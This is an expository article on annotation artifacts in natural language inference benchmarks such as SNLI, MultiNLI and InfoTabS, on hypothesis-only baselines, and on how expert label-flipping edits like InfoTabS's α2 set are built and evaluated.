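# Adversarial test sets for natural language inference made by editing hypotheses

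## Annotation artifacts and why an ordinary test split hides them

Natural language inference (NLI), called recognizing textual entailment in older work, is the task of deciding how a short sentence, the hypothesis, relates to a given text, the premise. The hypothesis is labeled an entailment if the premise makes it definitely true, a contradiction if the premise makes it definitely false, and neutral otherwise. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." The hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick.

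In 2018 it came to light that a program can often guess the labels in the standard natural language inference benchmarks without the premise, because the people who wrote the hypotheses left telltale patterns in them. The test sets contain the same patterns as the training data, so a high score may come from inference or from guessing. One remedy is an edited test set, in which experts change a few words in each held-out hypothesis so that the correct label changes but the reasoning stays like that of the training data. The clearest example is the α2 test set of InfoTabS, a 2020 benchmark whose premises are tables.

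### How crowd workers write hypotheses

Until the mid-2010s, the hand-labelled collections for natural language inference were small, often with fewer than a thousand examples, which is far too few to train a neural network. To build a larger one, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, paid about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The example with the dogs comes from the workers' instructions. The resulting Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 sentence pairs.

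Tying the premise and hypothesis to the scene in one photo removes most of the doubt about whether they describe the same event, which can change the label. For example, if the premise is that a boat sank in the Pacific and the hypothesis is that a boat sank in the Atlantic, the pair is a contradiction if both describe the same event, but neutral if they may describe different ones. Asking for one hypothesis per label also keeps the labels balanced, so always guessing the most common label is right only about 34% of the time.

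Bowman and colleagues did check the labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, including all of the development and test sets, four more workers each chose a label. A label with at least three of the five votes, counting the writer's, became the gold label, the one treated as correct. About 98% of these pairs reached such a majority. But the workers judged each pair separately, and every pair can have the right label even when certain words appear mostly in hypotheses with one label.

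The writing task also encourages lopsided data. A worker who must quickly write a false caption will choose something that is false of almost any photo. Most captions describe people doing things, so writing that the person is asleep or that nobody is there nearly always works. Bowman and colleagues had to warn workers against reusing one sentence for many captions. The instructions may have made the problem worse, since the sample entailment contains "animals" and "outdoors", the sample neutral sentence adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and workers often did both.

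An annotation artifact is a pattern in the hypotheses, left by the way annotators wrote them, that predicts the label without the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gave these patterns their usual name.

### Guessing the label without the premise

They tested for artifacts by training fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. A hypothesis-only classifier like this gets no premises in training or testing, so if the labels depended on the premise, it should do no better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI it reached 67.0% accuracy, against 34.3% for the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor whose premises come from many kinds of text (such as fiction, letters and telephone speech), it reached 53.9% on test items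 from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on items from other genres, against about 35% for the most common label. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

To find the words responsible, they scored each word against each label by pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

The score is zero when a word and a label are independent, and it rises as they occur together more often than chance predicts. Adding 100 to the raw counts kept rare words from topping the list by luck.

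In SNLI, entailed hypotheses tend to use generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and vague quantities such as "at least". Neutral hypotheses often contain modifiers and superlatives ("tall", "sad", "favorite") and clauses of cause or purpose. Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no" and "sleeping", and also "cat", probably because many of the premises describe photos of dogs. Length also helps predict the label, since the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. No single word appears in much of the data, so the 67% accuracy of a classifier that sees only the hypothesis comes from many small patterns. Banning a short list of words is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

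Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently ran the same kind of check on more datasets. They removed the part that reads the premise from a standard neural model for the task, then trained the model on ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses come from | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) |
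|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote them to order | 69.00 | 34.28 |
| MultiNLI (same genres, development set) | workers wrote them to order | 55.52 | 35.45 |
| SPR | templates about the roles of people and things in an event | 86.57 | 65.44 |
| FN+ | automatic paraphrase of one word | 61.11 | 57.48 |
| SciTail | science exam questions and their answers | 66.56 | 60.04 |
| JOCI | automatic generation, with human labels | 62.61 | 57.26 |
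| SICK | rules applied to existing sentences | 56.87 | 56.87 |
| MPE | simplified photo captions | 42.40 | 42.40 |
| ADD-1 | one adjective added or removed | 85.27 | 85.27 |
| DPR | a pronoun replaced by a noun | 49.95 | 49.95 |

Relative to always guessing the most common label, the hypothesis-only model gains most on the two datasets whose hypotheses workers wrote on request. Its accuracy is double that baseline on SNLI and more than half again as high on MultiNLI. Poliak and colleagues don't attribute every gain to how the dataset was built, and the other gains do seem to have different causes. In FN+, the automatic paraphrases were often ungrammatical, and the model appears to have learned that bad grammar goes with "not entailed". In SPR, it could answer from the meaning of words, since experts are sentient and a campaign is not, whatever the premise. This is hardly a flaw in how the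 hypotheses were written. A good hypothesis-only score is therefore a reason to look for artifacts, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

Simple counts reveal artifacts in SNLI. Poliak and colleagues computed the share of each word's occurrences that fall under each label. For contradiction, the share was 1.00 for "Nobody" and 0.88 for "sleeping". In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) did the same for short phrases and found that 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions.

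### Why a random split cannot catch this

The usual way to test a machine learning model is to train it on a random part of the data and score it on the rest. This catches a model that has memorized its training examples, but not one that relies on artifacts, because a random split leaves the artifacts about equally common in both parts. If 88% of training hypotheses with "sleeping" are contradictions, then about 88% of test hypotheses with "sleeping" will be too, and a model that has learned the rule "sleeping means contradiction" will be right about as often on the test set as on the training set.

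Such a rule is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. The paper gives the example of a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to random guessing when the shapes change corners, because it learned location instead of shape. Both rules fit the training data equally well, and no test with the same layout could have shown which one the network had learned.

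SNLI's split is stricter than a plain random one. Bowman and colleagues let each photo caption appear in only one of the training, development and test sets, so a model cannot benefit from having seen a test premise in training. But the artifacts are in the hypotheses, which the same pool of workers wrote for all three sets.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tried splitting the data by worker instead, so that the test examples came from people who wrote none of the training examples. A few workers usually write most of a dataset, and even MultiNLI's 402,517 examples come from only 380 people. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy fell by up to 23 points under this split. On MultiNLI the effect was small and went in both directions, which Geva and colleagues attribute to the dataset's size and its more even spread of work. The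 result is also consistent with most MultiNLI workers sharing the habits that matter, since separating the workers would then remove few of them.

More data does not help either. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a short argument for this. Suppose there are two labels, and that in unbiased language a certain word goes equally often with each. Now suppose that a writer who thinks of an example with the word and the second label throws it away with probability *r* and starts again. For every example with the word and the first label that survives, only 1 − *r* examples with the second label do. The word's share under the first label is then

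$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With *r* = 0.5 that is two thirds, at a thousand examples or at a million. What does change with size is how small a bias shows up above the noise. Their test statistic for a word with *n* occurrences and an observed share *p̂* under some label is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0 (1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where *p₀* is the unbiased share, one third for SNLI. A word with a 36% share has a *z* of about 0.6 if it occurs 100 times and about 5.7 if it occurs 10,000 times. The second value is enough to count as an artifact even after correcting for the 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary. By this test the artifacts include words as dull as "for" and "to", which lean neutral.

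Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that in a proper test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. Real text does not meet this strong requirement. The requirement makes more sense as a standard for test sets, because it defines exactly what information a model must not be able to use as a shortcut.

### Whether trained models take the shortcut

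Hypothesis-only scores are evidence of artifacts in the data, but they can't be used to determine whether a model that also sees the premise relies on those artifacts.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). They then tested three strong models of the time, which saw the premises as well as the hypotheses. The best of them scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues made a sharper division, in which every telltale phrase in a hard item points to a wrong label. RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, scored 98.9% on their easy items and 75.8% on their hard ones. These large gaps don't cleanly measure reliance on artifacts, because a hypothesis whose wording goes against its label may also require a harder inference.

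*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether trained classifiers rely on suspected cues. A language model rewrote MultiNLI pairs to remove a cue while keeping the label the same, and the study measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. It fell for 9 of 10 cues with BERT, an earlier pretrained model, and for 6 with RoBERTa, which did not depend on the contradiction cues that BERT used. So a model may not use every correlation in the data, and models differ in which ones they use.

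Models can still exploit annotation artifacts in SNLI. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model, on SNLI with and without the premises. It reached 89.4% accuracy with them and 61.6% without, nearly double the 33.3% expected by chance. In the training data, all 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" were in contradictions. Román Jaimes argues that the baseline for the task should be 61.6% instead of 33.3%, since any accuracy between the two probably comes from spurious cues. The higher baseline seems right, but the reason given for it goes a little too far. A model can answer 61.6% of the items from cues, but the full model may answer many of those by inference. Cues can also yield more than 61.6%, since fastText, an older and simpler model, had reached 67.0%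 without premises.

Older datasets still contain artifacts. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports that a plain word-based classifier still gets 54.3% on MultiNLI when given only the hypotheses. Some builders of new benchmarks now run this hypothesis-only check themselves. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark on Southeast Asian culture, two models without the premises had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 21–29%, below chance.

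### What an edited test set has to do

Gururangan and colleagues saw two problems with the simplest fix, which is to delete the easy items. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word predict "not a contradiction", which is a new artifact. It would also remove inferences worth testing, such as that a dog is an animal. Rewriting hypotheses avoids both problems if the rewriting meets two conditions.

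First, the edits must break the link between cue and label. If the premise describes running dogs, changing "The pets are sitting on a couch" to "The pets are not sitting on a couch" makes the hypothesis true. A model that has learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction gets it wrong. The link must be broken across the whole set, because the writing habits of human editors, and of the language models that now make many such edits, can introduce new cues that models could exploit in the same way.

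Second, the edit must change nothing else. The kind of premise, the vocabulary, the sentence length and the reasoning needed to reach the answer should all match the training data. If the edited hypotheses also contain rarer words or need an extra step of arithmetic, a model's score might fall for any of these reasons, and nobody could tell how much of the fall was due to the shortcut.

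## How the hypotheses are rewritten to flip the label

InfoTabS is a good case for studying these edits because it has one test set with rewritten hypotheses and a comparable one with unedited hypotheses. Its premises are Wikipedia info-boxes, the panels of facts beside many articles. Each info-box has a title and rows that pair a key, such as "Released", with a value, such as a date.

### How workers wrote the original hypotheses

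For *INFOTABS*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2020) collected 2,540 different info-boxes on people, films, albums, cities and many other subjects. They left out tables with fewer than three rows, tables with cells in other languages (such as Latin plant names) and tables too technical for a general reader. They also removed images and split large tables at their subheadings.

As with SNLI, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers wrote the hypotheses. For 50 cents, a worker read one table and wrote one sentence that was true given the table, one that was false, and one that might or might not be true. Three workers did this for each table, so a table normally has nine hypotheses. Gupta and colleagues removed ungrammatical sentences and posted the task again, which left a few tables with more than nine.

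Two pilot studies had helped refine the task, according to slides by Gupta and colleagues. To avoid hypotheses that were easy to guess, the instructions told workers not to restate a row, make trivial changes such as adding "not" or altering a number, or bring in names and little-known facts from outside the table. Workers earned a 10% bonus for sentences that drew on several rows.

These precautions did not remove the artifacts, and a classifier that saw only the hypotheses still did far better than chance on ordinary test items.

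### Three test sets

Gupta and colleagues argue that a single fixed test set is not enough to rank models, because a large model can learn patterns in the data that people don't notice and that mimic reasoning. They propose several test sets of similar size that differ in controlled ways, so that a drop in score between sets is a clue to what the model overfitted.

| Split | Tables | Pairs | How it relates to the training data |
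|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,740 | 16,538 | |
| Development | 200 | 1,800 | same kinds of table, hypotheses as written |
| α1 | 200 | 1,800 | same kinds of table, hypotheses as written |
| α2 | 200 | 1,800 | same kinds of table, labels flipped by experts |
| α3 | 200 | 1,800 | kinds of table absent from the training data |

The α3 tables cover subjects such as diseases, festivals and train lines. They also average 13.1 rows, compared with 8.8 in the training data, so a low score on α3 could come from the new subjects, the longer tables or a different mix of inferences. α2 is a more controlled comparison because its tables come from the same categories as the training tables.

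Of the 31 workers who wrote the α2 hypotheses, 30 had also written training hypotheses, and those 30 wrote 1,797 of the 1,800 α2 hypotheses. These hypotheses therefore probably had much the same artifacts as the training data before anyone edited them.

### What the experts changed

Gupta and colleagues started with tables that appear in no other split and hypotheses like those in α1. Expert annotators then rewrote each entailment as a contradiction and each contradiction as an entailment, changing as few words as possible. They left the neutral hypotheses unchanged. In the paper's example, the table entails "Album X was released in the 21st century", and changing "in" to "before" makes the hypothesis a contradiction.

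*Enhancing Tabular Reasoning with Pattern Exploiting Training* (2022) reports that each table in the three test sets has three hypotheses per label. In α2 the experts therefore flipped about 600 entailments and 600 contradictions and left 600 neutrals unchanged, so the labels remained balanced.

The experts changed about 2.2 words per hypothesis on average, and no more than two words in 72% of the hypotheses. The paper does not make clear whether these figures include the untouched neutrals. If they do, the experts changed about 3.3 words per edited hypothesis on average, and no more than two words in only 58% of them. The hypotheses average a little over nine words, so in either case most of the worker's wording remains on average.

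The data release of Gupta and colleagues has one file for α2 and lists no separate file for the original wordings. Users can therefore compare a model's average on α1 with its average on α2, but can't check whether the model got a particular hypothesis right before the edit and wrong after it. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) keeps the original and edited versions together by grouping a test item with small variants of it, most of which have a different gold label.

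They also recommend that a dataset's designers do the editing, since it is hard to explain to crowd workers exactly which distinctions the dataset should test. But crowd workers can do it. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid Mechanical Turk workers to revise SNLI hypotheses, and discarded about 9% of the data after checking it.

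### Edits on one table

The table below describes *In Rainbows*, an album by Radiohead. It comes from the InfoTabS training data, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, and its rows have been reordered.

| Key | Value |
|---|---|
| Producer | Nigel Godrich |
| Genre | Alternative rock, art rock, experimental rock, art pop |
| Released | 10 October 2007 |
| Length | 42:39 |
| Recorded | February 2005 – June 2007 |
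| Label | Self-released, Xurbia Xendless, XL, TBD |

The next table shows hypotheses that workers wrote about this album. The edits are illustrations in the style of α2 and are not part of the dataset.

| Worker's hypothesis | Label | Illustrative edit | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It took over two years to record In Rainbows." | entailment | "over" → "under" | contradiction |
| "In Rainbows was released a few weeks before Halloween." | entailment | "before" → "after" | contradiction |
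| "In Rainbows is less than 40 minutes long." | contradiction | "less" → "more" | entailment |
| "In Rainbows had more than 10 tracks." | neutral | "more" → "fewer" | still neutral |

Each edit that flips the label changes the result of a comparison but leaves the steps needed to judge the hypothesis almost unchanged. To judge either version of the recording hypothesis, a reader finds the "Recorded" row, works out that the sessions spanned 28 months, and compares that with two years. Both versions of the Halloween sentence require knowing that Halloween is on 31 October.

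### Why one direction is harder than the other

An editor can often make a true sentence false without looking at the table. For example, this table entails the made-up hypothesis "Nigel Godrich produced In Rainbows", and almost any other producer's name would make it false. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) relied on this in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* when they built a further set of edited InfoTabS items. A program can turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction by replacing a name with a random one of the same type.

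To change a contradiction to an entailment, the editor has to find a replacement that makes the hypothesis true. If the hypothesis is "Brian Eno produced In Rainbows", a random replacement will almost certainly be another wrong name, and only the "Producer" row has the right one. Similarly, "In Rainbows is less than 40 minutes long" stays false if 40 becomes 41 or 42 and turns true at 43. Gupta and colleagues (2021) therefore had a human annotator make all changes from contradiction to entailment.

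Exact opposites are an exception. If "less than 40 minutes" is false, then "more than 40 minutes" must be true unless the album lasts exactly 40 minutes, so the editor hardly needs the table. Adding or removing "not" also works in both directions. But an editor who relied on these tricks would make the test set predictable in a new way, for example by putting "not" mostly in entailments. Near-opposites are riskier because an album that did not come out a few weeks after Halloween may not have come out a few weeks before it either.

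Even in the easy direction, an edit sometimes fails to flip the label. Some rows have several values, so changing "art pop" to "art rock" in a sentence about this album's genre leaves it true. The edit also assumes that the table is complete. The info-box could omit a second producer, so on a strict reading "Brian Eno produced In Rainbows" would be neutral. In their analysis of InfoTabS, Gupta and colleagues assume that a row lists everything relevant to its key, so the record labels in a band's table are the band's only labels. This convention turns many otherwise neutral hypotheses into contradictions, and annotators need to know about it before they judge the edited items.

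### Why the neutrals stay as they are

A hypothesis is usually neutral because the table lacks the information needed to judge it. The table for *In Rainbows* has no row for tracks, so "more than 10 tracks", "fewer than 10 tracks" and "exactly 12 tracks" are all neutral. To get another label, the editor must either add a row to the table or change what the sentence is about. The 2021 study avoided neutrals because they would require adding to the table. Changing what the sentence is about would break the rule that an edit should leave the reasoning unchanged.

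Some neutral hypotheses are easy to flip. One worker wrote "Nigel Godrich has only produced one album", which is neutral because the table doesn't cover the rest of Godrich's career. Changing "only produced one" to "produced at least one" makes the table entail it. Kaushik and colleagues had their workers revise each hypothesis, including the neutral ones, to fit each of the other two labels. For a premise about a woman washing dishes on a river bank, one worker turned a neutral hypothesis into an entailment by deleting "while camping".

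Edits toward neutral tend to depart further from the original meaning. In another of their examples, the premise describes an athlete running down a street, and the hypothesis "A woman is sitting on a white couch" contradicts it. The neutral revision, "A woman owns a white couch", changes only a few words but describes what the woman owns instead of what she is doing.

*Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) describes a benchmark with a similar shortage of "unknown" items. It turned "yes" items into "no" items by reversing the polarity of the hypotheses, from affirmative to negative or the reverse. This gave 575 "yes" items and 321 "no" items, but only 145 "unknown" ones. To even out the numbers, a language model wrote 15 variants of each "unknown" item and 4 of each "yes" item.

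Another option is to keep the neutral label and make the hypothesis harder to recognize as neutral. In *TabPert*, Jain, Rai and colleagues (2021) describe an editing tool from the InfoTabS group and advise annotators to add a true fact from the table to each neutral hypothesis, which would give something like "In Rainbows, which Nigel Godrich produced, had more than 10 tracks." The sentence shares more words with the table, as entailed hypotheses often do, but remains neutral. α2 has no such edits, so a model that recognizes neutral hypotheses by their wording can still do so there.

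### Checking the new labels

An edit meant to create a contradiction may not create one. After the edits, Gupta and colleagues asked five Mechanical Turk workers to label each pair in the development set and the three test sets. The labeling results for α2 are close to those for α1.

| Measure | α1 | α2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which at least three of the five agreed | 97.48% | 96.77% |
| Human accuracy (majority label matches gold label) | 84.04% | 83.88% |
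| Cohen's kappa, majority label against gold label | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Fleiss' kappa, among the five annotators | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed rate of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the rate expected by chance. In α2, 1,742 pairs had a majority label, which matched the gold label on 1,510 of them (86.7%). With three equally common labels, chance agreement is about a third, which gives (0.867 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.80. Human accuracy is a little lower than 86.7% because the 58 pairs with no majority count as misses.

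So the edits did not make the set noticeably harder for people, which is important to establish before attributing a low score to a model's weakness. The α2 pairs may be slightly more ambiguous, since Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among the five annotators, is lower on α2, and all five gave the same label to 48% of α2 pairs, against 51% in α1. The published figures also pool the edited hypotheses with the unedited neutral ones, so they would partly hide a problem confined to the edited ones. That problem could be large only if the α2 neutrals were unusually easy.

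The bigger worry is that the gold label in both InfoTabS sets is the one the writer or editor intended, whatever the five annotators thought, whereas SNLI uses the majority vote. No majority of fresh annotators supports the gold label on 290 of the 1,800 α2 pairs (16%), and the share is the same in α1. On 45 of the α2 pairs, all five annotators agreed on a different label. They may have been careless on some of these, but five people are less likely to make the same mistake than one editor is to make it alone.

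Other projects have had similar trouble with labels that depend on a writer's intention. For *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), three team members wrote an entailed, a contradicting and a neutral sentence for each of about 30 sentences from mathematics abstracts. Although this fixed the labels in advance, the team still found it hard to get consistent data. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) rechecked FOLIO, an inference dataset that includes formal-logic translations of its sentences, and corrected 8.4% of its labels.

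### What goes wrong

Vague boundaries cause many bad flips. The 2021 study uses a table for the album *Breakfast in America*, released on 29 March 1979, with the hypothesis that it came out "at the end of 1979". Changing "end" to "start" is supposed to turn this contradiction into an entailment, but some readers would not call late March the start of the year. "In the first half of 1979" would be clear, though it changes a few more words. One of the revisions in Kaushik and colleagues' data has a similar flaw. The premise mentions a lady with a baby and four other children, and the worker changed "three children" to "many children" to get an entailment. Readers may disagree about whether five is many and whether all five are hers.

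The labels of some sentences also change over time. For example, "In Rainbows was released over ten years ago" became true in October 2017. The InfoTabS data release includes an instruction to treat 2019 as the current year where it matters. An editor who flips the label of such a sentence should use the same date as the annotators who will check it.

An edit meant to produce a contradiction can also produce a neutral hypothesis by accident. For example, "Some of In Rainbows was recorded in 2006" follows from the recording dates. Changing "Some" to "Most" makes the hypothesis neutral, because the band may or may not have done most of the recording that year. Changing "Some" to "None" makes it a contradiction. An edit can also make a hypothesis neutral by introducing a subject the table doesn't cover, such as by changing "record" to "write" in the sentence about how long the album took.

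Small edits can also break the grammar. Changing "one" to "two" in "In Rainbows has one producer" means that "producer" must become plural too. Uncorrected errors can be a cue to the label, as they seem to have been in the FN+ dataset. For the Japanese benchmark, every reversed sentence was reviewed, and those that sounded unnatural were dropped. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), which used a language model to write the hypotheses for a Turkish benchmark, had annotators discard ungrammatical pairs and correct wrong labels. It also capped the number of contradictions that use an explicit negation.

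### A procedure for benchmark builders

Making such a test set takes little work compared with building a dataset. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit for most of their contrast sets. At that rate, the 1,200 or so flips in a set like α2 would take 20 to 60 hours. Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers took about four minutes per sentence. At the InfoTabS rate of 36 cents for nine labels, five fresh labels on each of 1,800 pairs would cost $360 before fees. The steps below combine these projects' practices with fixes for the problems above.

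1. List the kinds of inference that the benchmark should test, and settle the conventions on which labels depend, such as whether a table is complete and which year counts as the present.
2. Set aside premises of the same kinds as the training premises, with hypotheses from the same pool of writers. Keep an unedited test set of the same size for comparison.
3. Choose editors who know the dataset well, and don't show them any model's answers while they edit. Gardner and colleagues accept trying a model on a handful of early edits to see which phenomena deserve attention, but they warn that watching its outputs during the real work biases the set toward that model's quirks.
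4. For each entailment and contradiction, open the premise and mark the rows that decide the label. The TabPert tool has annotators record these rows along with the type of edit, which later makes it possible to sort a model's errors by cause.
5. Change the fewest words that clearly reverse the label, and check that the same rows still decide it. If a one-word change leaves a borderline case, use a longer and clearer one.
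6. Save the original wording next to the edited one.
7. Leave the neutrals alone or add true facts to them, and in either case report scores on neutrals separately.
8. Vary the edits. Count how often each word, especially "not" and the common comparatives, now appears under each label, and redo some edits if a new pattern has formed.
9. Give the edited set and the unedited one to annotators who took no part in the editing, with at least three per pair, and do not show them the intended labels. Compute agreement and human accuracy for each label and for each set.
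10. Examine every pair on which the majority disagrees with the intended label or on which there is no majority. Kaushik and colleagues accepted the verdict of their three checkers when it was unanimous and reviewed the other pairs themselves. Correct or remove the bad pairs, then restore the balance of labels.

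## What flipping the label does to a shortcut

A label-flipping edit leaves most of the worker's wording in place, so the artifacts in it still point to the original label as strongly as before. A model that relies on them will usually predict that label, which is now wrong.

### The arithmetic of a flip

Take a hypothesis-only classifier that is right on a share *n* of the neutral hypotheses and a share *a* of the entailments and contradictions. On those last two labels it sometimes gives exactly the opposite label, calling an entailment a contradiction or the reverse. Let *b* be how often that happens. (The rest of the time, it wrongly guesses neutral.) If the three labels are equally common, its accuracy is

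$$\frac{n + 2a}{3}$$

Now flip the entailments and contradictions and leave the neutrals alone, as the α2 experts did, and suppose that the edits change none of the classifier's guesses. On a flipped hypothesis, the old guess is right only if it was the opposite of the old label. The accuracy becomes

$$\frac{n + 2b}{3}$$

With *n* = 0.65, *a* = 0.60 and *b* = 0.25, accuracy falls from 61.7% to 38.3%. On the flipped hypotheses alone, it falls from 60% to 25%, which is worse than random guessing. Erasing the cues would have lowered accuracy on those items only to about a third.

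The overall score can hide this. Suppose the classifier is equally accurate on all three labels and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong ones, so that *n* = *a* and *b* = (1 − *a*)/2. Its accuracy on the edited set is then (*a* + 1 − *a*)/3, which is one third for any value of *a*, because the accuracy gained on the neutrals cancels the accuracy lost on the other two labels. So a hypothesis-only score at chance on a set like α2 doesn't mean that the set is free of artifacts.

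### Hypothesis-only scores on InfoTabS

Gupta and colleagues trained several classifiers on the InfoTabS hypotheses without the tables. They also trained two versions of RoBERTa-Large, their largest model, replacing each table with "to be or not to be" in one and with a randomly chosen table in the other.

| Classifier | α1 (%) | α2 (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (a linear classifier) on words and word pairs | 60.61 | 45.89 | 14.7 |
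| BERT-Base | 63.45 | 49.65 | 13.8 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 62.76 | 50.65 | 12.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 60.48 | 48.26 | 12.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large, dummy premise | 59.78 | 48.91 | 10.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large, random table | 65.11 | 52.55 | 12.6 |

RoBERTa-Large starts close to the 61.7% in the example above but falls only about half as far, to 48.26% on α2. That is 10 points above the example's 38.3% and 15 points above chance, so something in the α2 hypotheses still helps a classifier that learned its cues from the training data.

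A classifier that relies on a shortcut may still label an edited hypothesis correctly if the edit changes the cue along with the label. When an editor adds "never" to make a true sentence false, the word was probably associated with contradiction in the training data too, so the classifier may switch to the correct label. Deleting "not" from a contradiction to make it true removes a similar cue, which may also lead the classifier to the correct label.

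The neutrals are the other source. They make up a third of α2 and keep all their old cues because nobody edited them. When RoBERTa-Large was given the table as a paragraph along with the hypothesis, its F1 score on neutrals was 77.85% on α1 and 80.36% on α2, while its F1 score on entailments fell from 74.69% to 57.06%.

The neutrals could account for the whole gap. In the arithmetic above, accuracy falls by 2(*a* − *b*)/3 between the two sets, so a fall of 12.2 points implies that *a* is only about 18 points larger than *b*. A classifier with *n* = 0.80, *a* = 0.51 and *b* = 0.32 would score about 60.5% on the originals and 48% after the flip, without any new cues. It would be good at recognizing neutrals and rather poor at telling entailments from contradictions. Hypothesis-only accuracy for each label would help settle this, but the per-label scores in the paper come from models that were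 also given the table.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the lower scores on α2 to the absence of the training data's artifacts. This seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because most of the workers' wording is still there and so, presumably, are its cues. The explanation fits α3 better, where the hypotheses are unedited and about unfamiliar kinds of table. The hypothesis-only RoBERTa-Large scores 48.89% on α3, nearly the same as on α2, so a fall of 12 points can't by itself show whether cues point to the wrong label or are missing.

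The comparison also uses the α1 hypotheses as a stand-in for the unedited α2 hypotheses, which came from different tables. With 1,800 pairs in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so the 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the original α2 hypotheses had stronger cues than those in α1, the edits weakened the shortcut more than this gap suggests.

This makes 33.3% the wrong baseline for the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues recommend comparing every model with the best score obtained without the right premise, which is 52.55% on α2.

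### Revising the premise or the hypothesis

An experiment by Kaushik and colleagues separates the effects of reversed cues and new ones much more cleanly. They started from 2,500 SNLI pairs with balanced labels. In one task, workers revised the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. In a separate task, workers kept the hypothesis and revised the premise. For example, "A woman is cutting something with scissors" entails "A woman uses a tool", and one worker changed the premise to "A woman is reading something about scissors" to get a contradiction. After checking, each original pair had four revised versions, two with a new premise and two with a new hypothesis. The test portion has 800 pairs of each kind.

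They then tested two models on the original and revised pairs. One was a hypothesis-only classifier built on a recurrent neural network, and the other was BERT, which saw both sentences. Always guessing the most common label gives about 35% accuracy on each set.

| Model | Training data | Originals (%) | Revised premises (%) | Revised hypotheses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only | all of SNLI | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |
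| Hypothesis-only | 8,300 SNLI pairs | 60.2 | 20.5 | 46.6 |
| Hypothesis-only | 8,300 original and revised pairs | 44.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 |
| BERT | all of SNLI | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| BERT | 8,300 SNLI pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| BERT | 8,300 original and revised pairs | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

The 15.4% accuracy is close to the 15.5% expected from a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. Revising the premise leaves the hypothesis unchanged, so the classifier must repeat its old guess. Each hypothesis now appears twice, once with each of the two labels it did not have before. If the old guess was right, as it was 69% of the time, it is now wrong both times, and if it was wrong, it matches one of the two new labels. The expected accuracy is therefore (1 − 0.69)/2, or 15.5%. The same calculation for the classifier trained on 8,300 pairs gives 19.9%, and the observed score was 20.5%.

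If the classifier's guesses had also stayed the same when workers revised the hypotheses, its accuracy on the revised hypotheses would also have been 15.5%. It was 53.2%, so the new wording recovered about 70% of the accuracy that unchanged guesses would have lost. The workers wrote hypotheses to fit a requested label, as the original SNLI workers had, and they brought back some of the same cues. The words they added most often included "no" and "inside" when they turned entailments into contradictions, and "there" and "outside" when they turned contradictions into entailments. In SNLI as a whole, "there" is the strongest single-word sign of entailment by the test of Gardner and colleagues.

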